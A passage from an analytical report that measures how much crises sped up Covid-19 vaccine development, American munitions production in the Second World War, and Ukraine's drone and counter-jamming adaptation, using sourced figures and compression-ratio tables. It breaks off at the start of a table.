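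Priority ratings put American vaccine orders ahead of others but did not increase the supply of filters or chemicals. By March 2021 most of the companies said supply shortages were no longer delaying them. But officials running the programme had evidence that the ratings were starting to crowd out makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. The health department blamed global demand more than the ratings.

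Mango thought the biggest obstacle was a lack of trained workers. A technician who departs from the procedure can contaminate a batch, and training takes time. In the meantime, the government lent 16 military staff to two plants as quality inspectors. Workers at Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Baltimore contaminated millions of doses of the Janssen vaccine, which the company had to throw away.

That plant is a warning about preparing in advance, because the government had paid to keep it in reserve for a decade. Mango concluded that keeping an idle plant in reserve is a flawed idea, and that the government would do better to pay a working vaccine plant to keep spare capacity and trained staff. Emergent replied that the original plan had been for 50 million doses of flu vaccine over four months, far below what Covid-19 required, and that the government had never sent the development work needed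 to keep the staff in practice. Mango and Emergent blame each other, but they agree that a plant is ready only if people have been using it.

GAO reports that the companies released an average of 8 million doses a week until mid-February 2021 and 24 million a week from late February to late March. They had released 226 million by March 29. At 24 million a week, they would have passed 300 million in the third week of April, about 11 months after the launch and nearly four months after the end of 2020.

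Under the programme, giving people the vaccines took longer than developing them. The first shots came seven months after the launch, and 70% of adults had received at least one dose seven and a half months after that. Supply was the main limit early on, and by late March vaccination sites had used 82% of the doses delivered. But the government had also been late to prepare for giving the shots. It made about $340 million available to states and other local authorities for preparations before vaccination began, and $140 million of that was due on December 15, the day after the first shots. By then it had committed about $13 billion to the whole programme. State officials complained that they did not know how many doses would arrive or when. Some local health departments had no part in the federal planning exercises.

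By summer there was enough vaccine for every adult, and those still unvaccinated were mostly people who did not want it. According to a Reuters article carried by Rappler, nearly 200 million Americans, or about 60% of the population, had been vaccinated by around the end of 2021. A government can order a factory to fill its contract first, but most adults could decline a vaccine.

### Three decades of groundwork

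Moderna and government scientists had settled on a design for their vaccine by January 13, 2020, two days after the genome appeared. They could do this because other people had already solved most of the problems. A messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine carries genetic instructions that cause the body's own cells to make a piece of the virus, which the immune system then learns to recognize. To make one, scientists needed four things:

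- a tiny shell of fat, called a lipid nanoparticle, to protect the fragile mRNA and get it into cells
- a chemical change to the mRNA, to prevent a violent immune reaction before it had done its work
- a way of turning these into a vaccine that people could safely receive
- a version of the virus's spike protein with the right shape

A less obvious problem was that the spike, which sticks out of the virus, changes shape as it fuses with a human cell. Antibodies work best against the shape it has before fusion, but the isolated protein tends to flip into the other one. The solution began with research on respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in babies. An RSV vaccine had failed in 1966, and researchers spent decades trying to understand why. In 2013 they identified the pre-fusion shape of RSV's own fusion protein. Some of the same scientists worked out the equivalent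 shape for a human coronavirus in 2016. A year later they showed that replacing two of the building blocks in the MERS coronavirus's spike with stiffer ones would hold it in the pre-fusion shape. Pfizer and Moderna both used this change in their Covid-19 vaccines.

Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, tried to find out how much the American government had paid for this work. They listed 205 scientists connected with the four inventions and traced the scientists' papers to grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They counted a grant as direct if one of these scientists held it and its subject was one of the inventions. They also added spending by the Defense Department and by the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the health department's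 office for emergency medicines.

| Source of direct US funding, 1985–2019 | Millions of 2022 dollars | Mostly for |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 148 | Moderna's Zika vaccine |
| NIH | 116 | Basic research and early trials |
| Defense Department | 72 | mRNA vaccines at CureVac and Moderna |
| Total | 337 | |

The total is almost certainly too low. Lalani and colleagues found another $5.9 billion in indirectly related grants, and they did not count funding from private investors or other governments, though Canada had funded much of the work on lipid nanoparticles and Germany had supported BioNTech's founders. They also cite a broader estimate of $943 million in NIH spending on mRNA vaccines. Even that is small next to the $31.6 billion the United States spent on mRNA Covid-19 vaccines from 2020 to March 2022, more than nine-tenths of which went to buying doses.

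The earlier research on mRNA vaccines was cheaper than Operation Warp Speed but took much longer. Researchers first tried an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993, and the first human trial, of a rabies vaccine, began in 2013. No emergency budget in 2020 could have made up for those 20 years if the work had not been done. Nobody in 1993 could have known that it would be needed for a coronavirus.

### Compression by stage

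Earlier outbreaks give a rough idea of how much time the groundwork saved. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, American government scientists took about 20 months to get from a gene sequence to the first injection of a volunteer. They took a little over three months for Zika in 2016 and two months for Covid-19, so most of the improvement came before the pandemic.

| Stage | Time in the crisis | Baseline | Compression ratio |
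|---|---|---|---|
| Genome to first human trial | 2 months | 20 months, SARS | 9 |
| Genome to first human trial | 2 months | Just over 3 months, Zika | 1.5 |
| Review of phase 2 data | 3 weeks | 6 months, the same company's normal practice | 9 |
| Safety follow-up before general use | 2 months | 6 months, ordinary license | 3 |
| Genome to emergency authorization | 11 months | 10 years, typical license | 11 |
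| Genome to full license | 19.5 months | 57 months, mumps | 3 |
| Launch to first shots | 7 months | 7.5 months, the plan | 1.1 |
| Launch to 300 million doses | About 11 months | 7.5 months, if the plan was for the end of 2020 | 0.7 |
| Delivery of some supplies | 4–12 weeks | 1 week, before the pandemic | 0.1–0.25 |

A ratio below 1 means the step took longer than its baseline. The highest ratios are for steps that consisted largely of waiting for a decision or repeating work already done on a similar vaccine, and the low ones are for manufacturing. The table omits uptake because there is no good baseline for vaccinating most of a country's adults with a new product.

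### What the programme itself added

Some of the speed did not come from Operation Warp Speed. Moderna's first trial began two months before the program launched, and the health department had already made awards to Janssen, Moderna and Sanofi in March and April. Pfizer's case is stronger evidence, because it developed its vaccine without American development money and still finished first, a week ahead of Moderna.

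In July 2020 Pfizer agreed to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 each. The government would pay as doses arrived, and only after the FDA had authorized the vaccine. Pfizer, a large company with its own factories, could afford to wait for its money. It carried the risk of failure and in return kept federal officials out of its plants. Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, got $430 million in April for trials and other development work, and then a $1.2 billion production contract with payments along the way. The government's spending on Moderna's clinical trials eventually reached about $1.7 billion, according to Lalani and colleagues.

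Pfizer also had government help. It had a guaranteed buyer for its first 100 million doses five months before authorization. Its partner BioNTech received $445 million from the German government to speed up development and expand manufacturing, and both companies relied on licensed technology that came out of American public research. They benefited from the FDA's pandemic guidance, as other developers did, and by early 2021 they had priority ratings as well. Pfizer's case therefore shows roughly what would have happened without the programme's development grants, but not what would have happened without any government help.

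The programme made more difference to the number of doses. In April 2021 the government expected 487 million doses by the end of May: 200 million each from Pfizer and Moderna, and 87 million from Janssen. Janssen's vaccine needed one dose and the others two, so this was enough for 287 million people, more than the country's 265 million adults. Pfizer's doses alone would have covered 100 million. The programme was not responsible for all of the other 187 million, because Moderna and Janssen would surely have made some doses without it. Pfizer might also have sold the United States more if its rivals had failed, although it fell short of its own early delivery promises.

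On this evidence, the programme probably did not speed up the first authorization by much, but it may well have brought mass vaccination forward by months. It also backed three different technologies in case one failed, since nobody knew in the summer of 2020 whether Pfizer's vaccine would work. Sanofi used a proven technology that was already in one of its flu vaccines, but disappointing early trial results delayed it badly. The two companies using mRNA, which had never been in a licensed vaccine, came first.

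### A different pathogen, and less groundwork

A vaccine for a less familiar virus would have taken longer, even with the same money and fear. If scientists had needed 20 months to reach a first trial, as they did for SARS, and everything after that had gone as it did in 2020, authorization would have come about 29 months after the genome became available. The compression ratio against the ten-year norm would then have been 4 instead of 11.

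Some pathogens are much harder to vaccinate against. HIV has been a visible threat since the 1980s, and research on a vaccine had cost about $15 billion by 2019, according to a study that Lalani and colleagues cite. That research has not yet produced a vaccine that works. Developers still lack a target that the immune system can hit reliably, and an emergency programme cannot create one on demand. Phase 3 trials would also take longer for a disease that spreads slowly or in a few places at a time.

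Since 2025 the United States has been dismantling part of the groundwork it has. The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts* reports that in May of that year the health department (HHS) revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. On August 5 HHS announced that BARDA would end or cut back 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and start no new ones, though a few projects in their final stages could continue. The two decisions affected about $1.1 billion, over three times the direct public investment that Lalani and colleagues counted for the 35 years before the pandemic.

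Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. justified the August decision by saying mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections". Scientists consider this unsubstantiated, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *HHS Announces Wind-Down of mRNA Vaccine Development Activities* (2025). Kennedy's statement also leaves out the vaccines' main benefit, which has been protection against severe illness and death. Madad, in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, calls the decision a dangerous reversal that puts millions of lives at risk.

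The effect on speed depends partly on what replaces the canceled projects. HHS named whole-virus vaccines as one alternative, but manufacturers generally have to grow the virus before they can make them. None of the technologies that Operation Warp Speed backed required this, which GAO counts among the reasons for their speed. A whole-virus vaccine may work well, but it is a poor choice for starting a trial two months after seeing a new genome.

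Much of the groundwork has survived. Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026), in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research*, found 178 active NIH grants related to RNA vaccines in late 2025, worth $1.65 billion over their lifetimes. Only six of them, worth $11 million, were specifically for influenza, which caused most of the recent pandemics before Covid-19. The canceled Moderna contract alone was worth over 50 times as much as those six grants.

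Companies are also continuing to develop mRNA technology, chiefly for cancer. Researchers presented more than 130 studies related to mRNA cancer vaccines at a single conference in June 2026 (Steenhuysen, 2026, *Cancer vaccines based on mRNA advance, despite US cuts*). In August, Moderna gained $45 billion in market value in a day after a success with a melanoma vaccine (Alvarado and Fidler, 2026, *Cancer vaccine win restores Wall Street's faith in Moderna*). Moderna's prospects in infectious disease have been less certain. The FDA at first refused to review its mRNA flu vaccine (Alvarado, 2026, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine*), though an advisory panel later supported the vaccine unanimously.

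Cancer funding will preserve much of the chemistry and many of the skilled staff. It is less likely to preserve the ability to make hundreds of millions of identical doses, because Moderna tailors its melanoma vaccine to each patient's tumor and makes it in tiny batches. It also will not pay anyone to work out the right protein shape for a virus that has not yet caused an epidemic.

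## American industry in the Second World War: how long conversion took

At constant prices, American factories produced about twenty times as many munitions in 1943 as in 1940, counting ships, aircraft and vehicles as well as guns and ammunition. By the time of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the government had been ordering weapons and building factories for a year and a half, and Britain and France had been paying to enlarge American aircraft plants for even longer. People who cite the increase in output as proof of what urgency can do often leave out this earlier period by counting from Pearl Harbor.

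### From the first board to the last car

In August 1939, just before Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked a board of businessmen to plan for mobilization. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, report that the board saw no need for more steel or aluminum capacity and wanted a single, all-powerful agency to run the economy in wartime. Roosevelt did not want such an agency, and he dissolved the board in November. The same month, Congress lifted its embargo on arms sales to countries at war, so Britain and France could buy American weapons if they paid cash and collected them.

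Large sums for rearmament came only after Germany attacked France and the Low Countries in May 1940. Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year from an industry that had built fewer than 4,000 in 1938. In June the Army adopted a $6 billion programme to equip 1.2 million men and build factories that could equip 4 million. In July, after nearly twenty years of tiny budgets, the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, said "today we have all of the money and no time" (quoted in Hacker).

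Production did not begin as soon as the money was available. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history The Army Air Forces in World War II, describes how aircraft buying almost stopped that summer. On June 28 Congress cut the permitted profit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8%, and manufacturers refused to sign. They also feared that a short emergency would leave them with useless factories, whose cost they could write off against tax only over 16 to 20 years. In August, seven weeks after Congress had voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. In October Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and shortened the write-off period to five years. The War Department had reduced the delay by letting manufacturers start buying tools and materials in mid-August, before they had contracts.

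Carmakers had little reason to hurry either, because sales had nearly doubled since 1938. Their industry used more steel and rubber than any other civilian industry, and the arms programme needed both. On April 17, 1941 William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who helped run the government's production office, proposed that the companies cut car output by 20% from August. Wanek points out that the cut was from record output, so it would hardly have reduced sales. A rival agency then announced a 50% cut without consulting Knudsen's office, and after much argument the government settled on 43% for the year to July 1942.

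After Pearl Harbor, the government stopped bargaining with carmakers. In January 1942 Roosevelt created the War Production Board to direct the war economy, and at its first meeting the board ordered carmakers to stop making cars once they had filled their January quotas. By July about 95% of the industry was doing defense work. The ban came nine months after Knudsen's first proposal, and the industry then converted in about six months. The six-month figure slightly understates how long conversion took, since much of the work was in new plants that the government had started building earlier.

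| Year | Main steps | Munitions output, billions of dollars at 1943 costs | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | The Army's $6 billion programme; work starts on new munitions plants | 2.8 | |
| 1941 | Military aid to allies under Lend-Lease; first cuts in car output | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| 1942 | End of car production | 31.6 | 3.7 |
| 1943 | A plan for rationing metals becomes compulsory | 56.4 | 1.8 |
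| 1944 | Output starts to fall in most categories | 61.3 | 1.1 |

### The plan that usually gets the credit

Most histories say that mobilization went badly until the government learned to plan. At first, officials relied on priority ratings, as their successors did for vaccine supplies in 2020. No official wanted to be responsible for delaying a vital weapon, so they gave the top rating, A-1, to so many contracts that it soon did little to help contractors get materials. The government added ratings above A-1, and then more above those.

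The Controlled Materials Plan was supposed to end this scramble. The War Production Board estimated future supplies of steel, copper and aluminum and divided them among seven agencies, including the Army and the Navy. Each agency divided its share among its main contractors, who passed ration numbers to their suppliers. The Board announced the plan in November 1942, started it on a trial basis in April 1943 and made it compulsory in July.

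Munitions output rose by nearly 80% between 1942 and 1943. In an influential 1951 history, the journalist Eliot Janeway credited the plan for this rise, and many historians agreed, including Rockoff in a 1984 book. But annual totals don't show how much of the rise came before the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore used the War Production Board's monthly index, and found that munitions output was already at 86% of its wartime peak by then.

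The economist Simon Kuznets's quarterly estimates also show war output rising only 2.3% between the second and fourth quarters of 1943. Copper production peaked in June and aluminum production in October, and both then declined because orders fell. In the third quarter of 1943, the agencies passed on only 93% of the rationed carbon steel they had received. If steel had still been desperately short, somebody would surely have used the rest.

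Landon-Lane and Rockoff also tested for breaks in trend, meaning months when the average monthly increase in a series changed by more than chance would explain. For total munitions and each of seven categories, they compared the average increase before and after each possible month and picked the month where the difference was most significant. They found a break in January 1942 in the total and in every category except combat and motor vehicles. A different test, which allows for several breaks in a series, gave nearly the same dates but found no break in the miscellaneous category either.

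| Period | Average change in total munitions, index points a month |
|---|---|
| July 1940 to January 1942 | +0.65 |
| January 1942 to December 1943 | +4.35 |
| After December 1943 | −0.77 |

Output growth did not speed up in any series when the plan took effect. Ammunition output began growing faster in February 1943, before the plan's trial period. Growth in gun output slowed from January 1943.

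A last test covered monthly growth in munitions output between Pearl Harbor and the peak. Output grew faster when more people were out of work, as one would expect if factories were drawing on idle labor. This relationship is strong for total output and most categories, but weak for aircraft and vehicles. The plan had no statistically significant effect on growth in the total or in any category. Most of its estimated effects are slightly positive, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

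### How good is the case for time to build?

Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that the slow start "may simply have been the inevitable result of time-to-build". A factory takes a year or two to finish and equip after the government orders it, and output then jumps without any reform. They compare the mobilization to a gold rush, in which high prices drew in companies and workers faster than any planner could have directed them. Before the war, critics had accused the aluminum producer Alcoa of expanding too slowly. Once the government offered contracts with good profits and little risk, Alcoa built new plants and tripled its output between 1941 and 1943.

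Their tests are strong evidence against the materials plan as the cause, but they do not test this explanation. Testing it would require finding out when work on the plants in each category began and how long it took, then checking whether that category's output started to rise after that much time.

The January 1942 break offers some indirect support. No factory ordered after Pearl Harbor could have been running within a month, so the extra output must have come from plants that already existed or were nearly finished. The vehicle category also fits, because it includes trucks, which the Army could take from civilian assembly lines, so it had less of the construction delay that would produce a sudden jump.

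Construction alone is a weaker explanation for why so many series turned upward in the same month. Shipyards, gun factories and aircraft plants take different lengths of time to build, so we would expect their output to turn upward in different months. The shared date suggests that entering the war itself made a difference, perhaps because factories worked longer hours and civilian goods stopped competing for metal.

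The break in the trend was much smaller in percentage terms. Output tripled in 1941, when the country was at peace for all but the last three weeks, and grew 3.7 times in 1942. The trends are in index points, and output that grows by a steady percentage adds more points every month. The nearly sevenfold increase in the trend, from 0.65 to 4.35, therefore mostly reflects how small output was at the start, not how much the war sped up production.

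### From trucks to bombers

Manufacturers delivered trucks quickly because the Army needed something close to what they already sold. The main obstacle was the legal requirement for competitive bidding, which had left the Army with many different models, each needing its own spare parts. New rules in 1940 let the Army negotiate with a few chosen manufacturers instead.

Ammunition needed new factories, since no civilian plant filled shells with explosive. In July 1940 the country could make 30 tons of smokeless powder and 12 tons of TNT a day, less than a tenth of what a single plant would later produce. The Army placed its first big contract that summer, and by the end of 1941 it had at least one plant of every essential type in operation. According to Hacker, a shell-loading plant took nine months to build on average, while no British ordnance plant had taken less than a year. A copper shortage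 kept many of the finished plants well below capacity at first.

Heavy guns took longer because boring and finishing the barrels requires specialized machine tools. In 1940 most American machine tools came from about 200 small firms averaging fewer than 100 employees. Every arms programme suddenly needed their tools, and delivery took six to twelve months. Wanek explains that companies often made the delay worse by ordering tools only after signing the main contract, when they already needed them. Toolmakers remembered the Depression and were afraid to expand or build up stocks. Eventually the government bought tools before it knew who would need them, starting with $235 million worth in May 1941, and distributed them from a common pool.

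Tank makers lacked experience as well as tools. Between 1920 and 1935 the Army had built 35 tanks, all by hand and all different. The Army had 28 tanks ready for combat when Germany invaded France. The War Department turned first to locomotive makers, who knew how to build heavy machines but only a few at a time. Knudsen then persuaded Chrysler to make tanks in a new plant. Chrysler had barely started on its first model, the M3, when the Army declared it obsolete and replaced it with the M4 Sherman. Chrysler's president, K. T. Keller, recalled after the war that the company "never once had all of the machine tools and equipment" its schedules required.

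American factories built about 330 tanks in 1940, 4,000 in 1941, 25,000 in 1942 and 29,500 in 1943. That growth was very fast by most standards, but output in 1942 was well short of the 45,000 tanks Roosevelt had demanded for that year. Car companies ran the plants that built more than half of the wartime total.

Bombers took the longest. Ford broke ground for its plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in the spring of 1941 and finished its first complete B-24 bomber in the autumn of 1942. It reached a rate of one bomber an hour in 1944, about three years after construction began. Ford was probably the world's most experienced mass producer, but an assembly line needs a settled design, and the B-24 kept changing. Ford made 372 modifications to the initial design, which took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. A new gun turret in the nose took another 260,000 hours in 1943.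 Ford responded by building the planes in blocks, finishing a fixed number to the old design while it prepared the tools for the next version. The Air Forces accepted that some bombers would be out of date when they left the factory.

### Learning on the job

A new factory with all its tools still produces slowly at first, because nobody in it has made the product before. Labor productivity in the government's merchant shipbuilding programme fell at the start and began to rise steadily only toward the end of 1942. Researchers attribute most of the gain at these yards to long runs of identical ships. Workers at destroyer yards, for example, began cutting parts from standard templates. Aircraft companies hired inexperienced people ahead of need and had their skilled workers train them, which held down output per worker in 1942. It rose sharply in 1943 and 1944, as new plants that each specialized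 in a single model came into use.

Economists often describe this kind of learning with a simple rule:

h(n) = h(1) × n^(−b)

Here h(n) is the labor needed for the nth ship or aircraft, and b measures how quickly people learn. If each doubling of total output cuts the labor needed by 20%, the 64th ship, six doublings after the first, takes 26% as much labor as the first. A government can pay for more shipyards, but each yard still has to build its first ships slowly. Splitting the same order among many new yards may even delay learning, unless the yards share what they find out.

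Across the whole munitions industry, employment rose from 6.1 million in September 1941 to 10.2 million in September 1943, or 1.7 times, while output per worker rose 3.7 times. Total output therefore grew about sixfold, mostly because each worker produced more. Not all of the gain in output per worker came from learning. The early figures include people who were in training or working on unfinished ships, and the later ones reflect better tools and a steadier supply of materials.

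### What was ready before Pearl Harbor

Aircraft had the longest head start, and foreigners paid for much of it. Britain and France ordered more than 1,500 American planes between the spring of 1938 and the outbreak of war. By September 1940 British purchases, including the French orders that Britain had taken over, came to more than 14,000. The Army Air Forces in World War II gives the total floor space of plants making airframes, engines and propellers:

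| Date | Floor space, millions of square feet |
|---|---|
| January 1939 | 9.5 |
| January 1940 | 13.1 |
| January 1941 | 25.5 |

The official history suggests that British and French money brought the peak of American aircraft production forward by as much as a year. This is a judgment, not a calculation, but it is believable because foreign orders had roughly quadrupled the country's capacity to make aircraft engines, mostly before the large American programme of June 1940 began.

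The peacetime trial contracts had mixed results. The rifle maker Winchester estimated that one contract let it start full production of the M1 rifle a year sooner. Army officials thought their studies of how to manufacture particular weapons had saved at least three months. But the Army's air arm got no money for trial contracts until 1940, partly because aircraft companies did not want the government to train carmakers as competitors. Surveys had also assigned factories to particular wartime products, but this did little for aircraft production because the law required competitive bidding. By the time Congress allowed negotiated contracts in July 1940, the new program had outgrown the assignments. Hacker's favorable view of prewar planning therefore fits rifles and shells much better than planes.

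The factories begun in 1940 and 1941 probably mattered more than the plans. By the time the United States entered the war, the War Department had completed 57% of its new plant construction. Private companies were reluctant to pay for plants that might stand idle after the war, so the government paid almost 90% of the cost of expanding aircraft production and owned most of the new ammunition plants. It hired experienced firms to run the ammunition plants, even firms that knew nothing about explosives. Quaker Oats and Procter & Gamble ran plants that filled bombs or shells.

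Building new plants made the early figures look worse. Steel and labor that went into a new plant in 1941 could not go into weapons that year, and members of Congress complained that the Army should first make full use of its existing plants. Germany had more or less done that, which gave it more weapons early but less room to increase production later. The apparent slow start in the United States was therefore partly the result of a decision to accept fewer weapons in 1941 in order to have more in 1943.

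The Depression had also left an unplanned reserve of idle factories and workers. Before the war, steel mills were making less than half as much as in 1929, and millions of people were looking for work. Hacker cites the historian Alan Gropman, who found that total industrial output grew about as fast during the mobilization as in the peacetime recovery of 1921 to 1925. If so, the war changed what American factories made much more than how fast their output grew. A country with full employment and busy factories would have had to take most of the workers and machines it needed for mobilization from other work.

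### Which clock to use

Planners between the wars had allowed 18 months for conversion, which can serve as a first baseline. The most convenient end date is July 1943, when output was at 86% of its peak.

| Clock starts | Months to July 1943 | Compression ratio against the 18-month plan |
|---|---|---|
| August 1939, Roosevelt's first mobilization board | 47 | 0.4 |
| June 1940, the Army's munitions programme | 37 | 0.5 |
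| December 1941, Pearl Harbor | 19 | 0.9 |

If conversion is counted from December 1941, the plan looks almost right. The planners had imagined the government taking control of the economy and starting everything on a single day, and the day of Pearl Harbor came closest to that. But they had not expected the 18 months of factory building that came before it, and without that, 19 months would hardly have been enough.

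Counting from August 1939 instead measures how long the country remained poorly armed after its president began to worry. That period includes months when neither Congress nor most voters wanted to prepare for war. It therefore makes industry look slower than it was, because factories could not start work before they received orders.

June 1940 is the most defensible start for build time, because that is when large orders and money began to flow. Hacker puts the time from then until peak production in the fall of 1943 at roughly two and a half years, but those dates are more than three years apart. Peak production is arguably too strict an endpoint, since a defense becomes useful well before then, and output in 1942 was already half that of 1944. But when the Army prepared to invade North Africa in November 1942, 29 months after the programme began, it had to choose between a smaller force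 with all its equipment and a larger one with half, and it chose the larger. Measured against the plan, 29 months still gives a ratio of only 0.6.

The plan may have been too optimistic, so the First World War provides a second baseline. The United States entered that war in April 1917, and Hacker estimates that its production would have peaked in 1919 or 1920 if the fighting had continued. That is two to three years after entering the war, compared with two years after Pearl Harbor, so the second mobilization was 1 to 1.5 times as fast as the first. But the United States had prepared very little before April 1917. If the second mobilization is counted from June 1940, it took about three and a half years and was only 0.6 to 0.9 times as fast. However, it was also far larger and its weapons were more complicated, which counts in its favor.

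Neither baseline supports a compression ratio much above 1.5 for the programme as a whole. Single steps had higher ratios against their own baselines, as with Winchester's rifle, but usually because somebody had prepared. No ordinary peacetime figure exists for comparison, because no government at peace would buy twenty times as many weapons within three years. The crisis made enormous orders possible and ended the arguments about profits and cars, but building and equipping the factories and training the workers still took years after the orders were placed.

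The United States had years to convert its industry because German and Japanese forces could not reach its factories, and because Britain and the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against Germany in the meantime. Roosevelt's advisers knew from the start that the decisive campaigns could not begin before 1943.

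## Ukraine's drones and jamming: fast adaptation against an enemy that adapts too

Since the full-scale invasion of February 2022, Ukraine has had to make its weapons within range of Russian missiles. It spread the work over many small workshops, and Russian strikes have not cut drone output much, according to *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn. The harder problem has been that no advantage lasts, because engineers on each side study the other's new devices and look for ways around them.

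### How an attack drone works and how jamming stops it

The most common weapon at the front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small craft with four propellers, a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot steers it into its target while watching the camera's picture in goggles. The drone depends on two radio links, a control link that carries the pilot's commands and a video link that sends back the picture. If either fails during the approach, the drone usually misses. A makeshift FPV drone that can destroy a tank costs as little as $400, according to Michael Newton's explainer for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

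Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequency a receiver is using, so that it can't pick out the real signal. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot transmits with power P from a distance d, and the jammer with power P′ from a distance d′, the jamming at the drone is stronger than the pilot's signal by a factor of

(P′ / P) × (d / d′)²

If the pilot's transmitter and the jammer have the same power, and the pilot is 8 kilometers from the drone while the jammer is 400 meters from it, the jammer's noise reaches the drone 400 times as strong as the pilot's commands. A drone is therefore most likely to lose contact just as it reaches the vehicle or trench that the jammer protects. Terrain and antennas change the numbers, and some radios tolerate more noise than others. According to *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026), which is based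 partly on visits to Ukrainian units and workshops, the hobby radios in early FPV drones tolerated little noise because their signals are weak by design.

Both armies came to rely on electronic warfare, which covers jamming, deceiving and intercepting radio signals. OSW's *Game of drones* (2025), a commentary from a research center in Warsaw, cites estimates that jammers stopped up to 75% of the drones the two sides used in 2024.

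### Moves and countermoves

In 2023 most FPV control links used one of two frequency bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz (MHz), so Russian troops could bring down large numbers of drones with portable jammers, according to *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*. For this Australian Army Research Centre study, Oleksandra Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and engineers and Australian defense officials.

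Ukrainian programmers responded with two programs, MILELRS and MILBETA, which they brought into wide use in the spring of 2024. Both were adapted from free software that hobbyists use to fly drones. They encrypted the pilot's commands, let the radio change frequency, and ran on the cheap electronics soldiers already had. Schwennesen and colleagues report that Ukrainian drones stopped falling out of the sky and that the Russians had to start jamming the video link instead. Russian engineers also recovered the Ukrainian software and worked on using it themselves.

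A video jammer has to overpower the drone's video signal where the pilot receives it. Ukrainian units therefore put relay drones between the pilot and the attacking drone, which keeps the pilot's equipment farther from the jammer but somewhat reduces picture quality. Other units moved the video signal to 10–12 gigahertz, where satellite signals help hide it. These measures helped, but video jamming is still a problem.

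Anyone with a receiver on the right frequency could also watch a drone's analog video and see where it was going. During 2024 and 2025 pilots moved toward digital links that hop between frequencies, which are harder to intercept or jam. Control links also spread out, over a range from roughly 300 to 1,200 MHz. A jammer that spreads its power over 900 MHz instead of the 47 MHz between the two old bands puts about a nineteenth as much into each megahertz. The alternative is to build many more jammers, which Ukraine did. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian companies produce 1.7 mln drones in 2024 against 1,200 in 2022* (2025) reports that output of jamming and radio reconnaissance equipment rose from 98 sets in 2023 to about 34,400 in 2024. Even so, Molloy finds gaps in coverage along the front.

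The next step was the fiber-optic drone, which unwinds a thin glass cable that carries commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, documented the first Russian example on March 7, 2024. Russia used these drones in large numbers from early 2025, and OSW counts them among its key advantages in pushing Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. By that summer they threatened every road to several Ukrainian towns near the front, and Ukrainian forces were hanging nets over highways, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects battlefield air interdiction*. But the weight of the spool reduces the amount of explosives a drone can carry, and the fiber catches on trees. One of Molloy's interviewees described drones that had to fly so slowly through the woods of Kursk that soldiers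 brought them down with shotguns.

Onboard guidance is another way to counter jamming. The pilot chooses a target, and the drone's computer recognizes it and steers for the last few hundred meters, where jamming is strongest. In October 2025 OSW judged that the technique needed more work before wide use, because the video was often too poor and the software could not reliably find a tank's weak spot. By mid-2026 Horowitz and colleagues could cite a Ukrainian system, the TFL-1, that continues on its own if its link to the pilot fails after a person has picked the target.

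Russia's long-range Shahed drones, an Iranian design, fly hundreds of kilometers to hit cities and power stations. They follow a planned route, so there is usually no pilot's signal to jam, although jammers can disturb their navigation. A Shahed costs about $35,000, while an air defense missile can cost hundreds of thousands or millions. Ukraine's cheaper answer is the interceptor drone, which costs $1,000 to $5,000 and usually works by ramming its target or exploding near it. A Ukrainian crew first destroyed a fixed-wing drone with an FPV drone in February 2024. Russia responded by fitting some Shaheds with detectors that sense an approaching interceptor and trigger evasive turns. In the summer of 2026, Russia began sending large numbers of jet-powered Shaheds, which fly about three times as fast.

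### What the production figures count

Molloy reports that seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and that more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million in 2025. Molloy calls this an increase of 900%. On those figures, output grew to 900 times its 2022 level, an increase of 89,900%.

The 900% figure comes from a different comparison. Molloy cites a Kyiv Post article about monthly output for it, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drone production soars, creating sky army ten times bigger* (2025) explains the same figure as a tenfold rise, from 20,000 to 200,000 drones a month within a year. The rise probably took place during 2024. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *A First Point View* gives 20,000 a month for 2024 and 200,000 for 2025, but it also puts total 2024 output at 2.2 million, an average of 183,000 a month. Both 2024 figures can be right only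 if 20,000 was the monthly output at the start of that year.

Molloy's two annual counts also cover different kinds of drone, since the 2022 figure is for drones in general and the 2025 figure is for FPV drones alone. OSW, however, reports that Ukraine expected to make 4.5 million drones of all types in 2025, including just over 2 million FPV drones. Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* reports that the army expected to receive 3 million FPV drones that year. The 4.5 million was therefore probably a forecast for all types, and actual FPV output was probably between 2 and 3 million.

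The starting figure is even less certain. Interfax-Ukraine, citing a ministry report, gives only 1,200 drones for 2022. The ministry left out drones that charities, city councils and military units ordered themselves, and volunteers supplied many of the drones the army flew in the first year. The 4.5 million figure is either 900 or 3,750 times the 2022 total, depending on which total is used, and neither ratio is very reliable.

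Growth from 2023 onward is easier to measure.

| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | Multiple of the year before |
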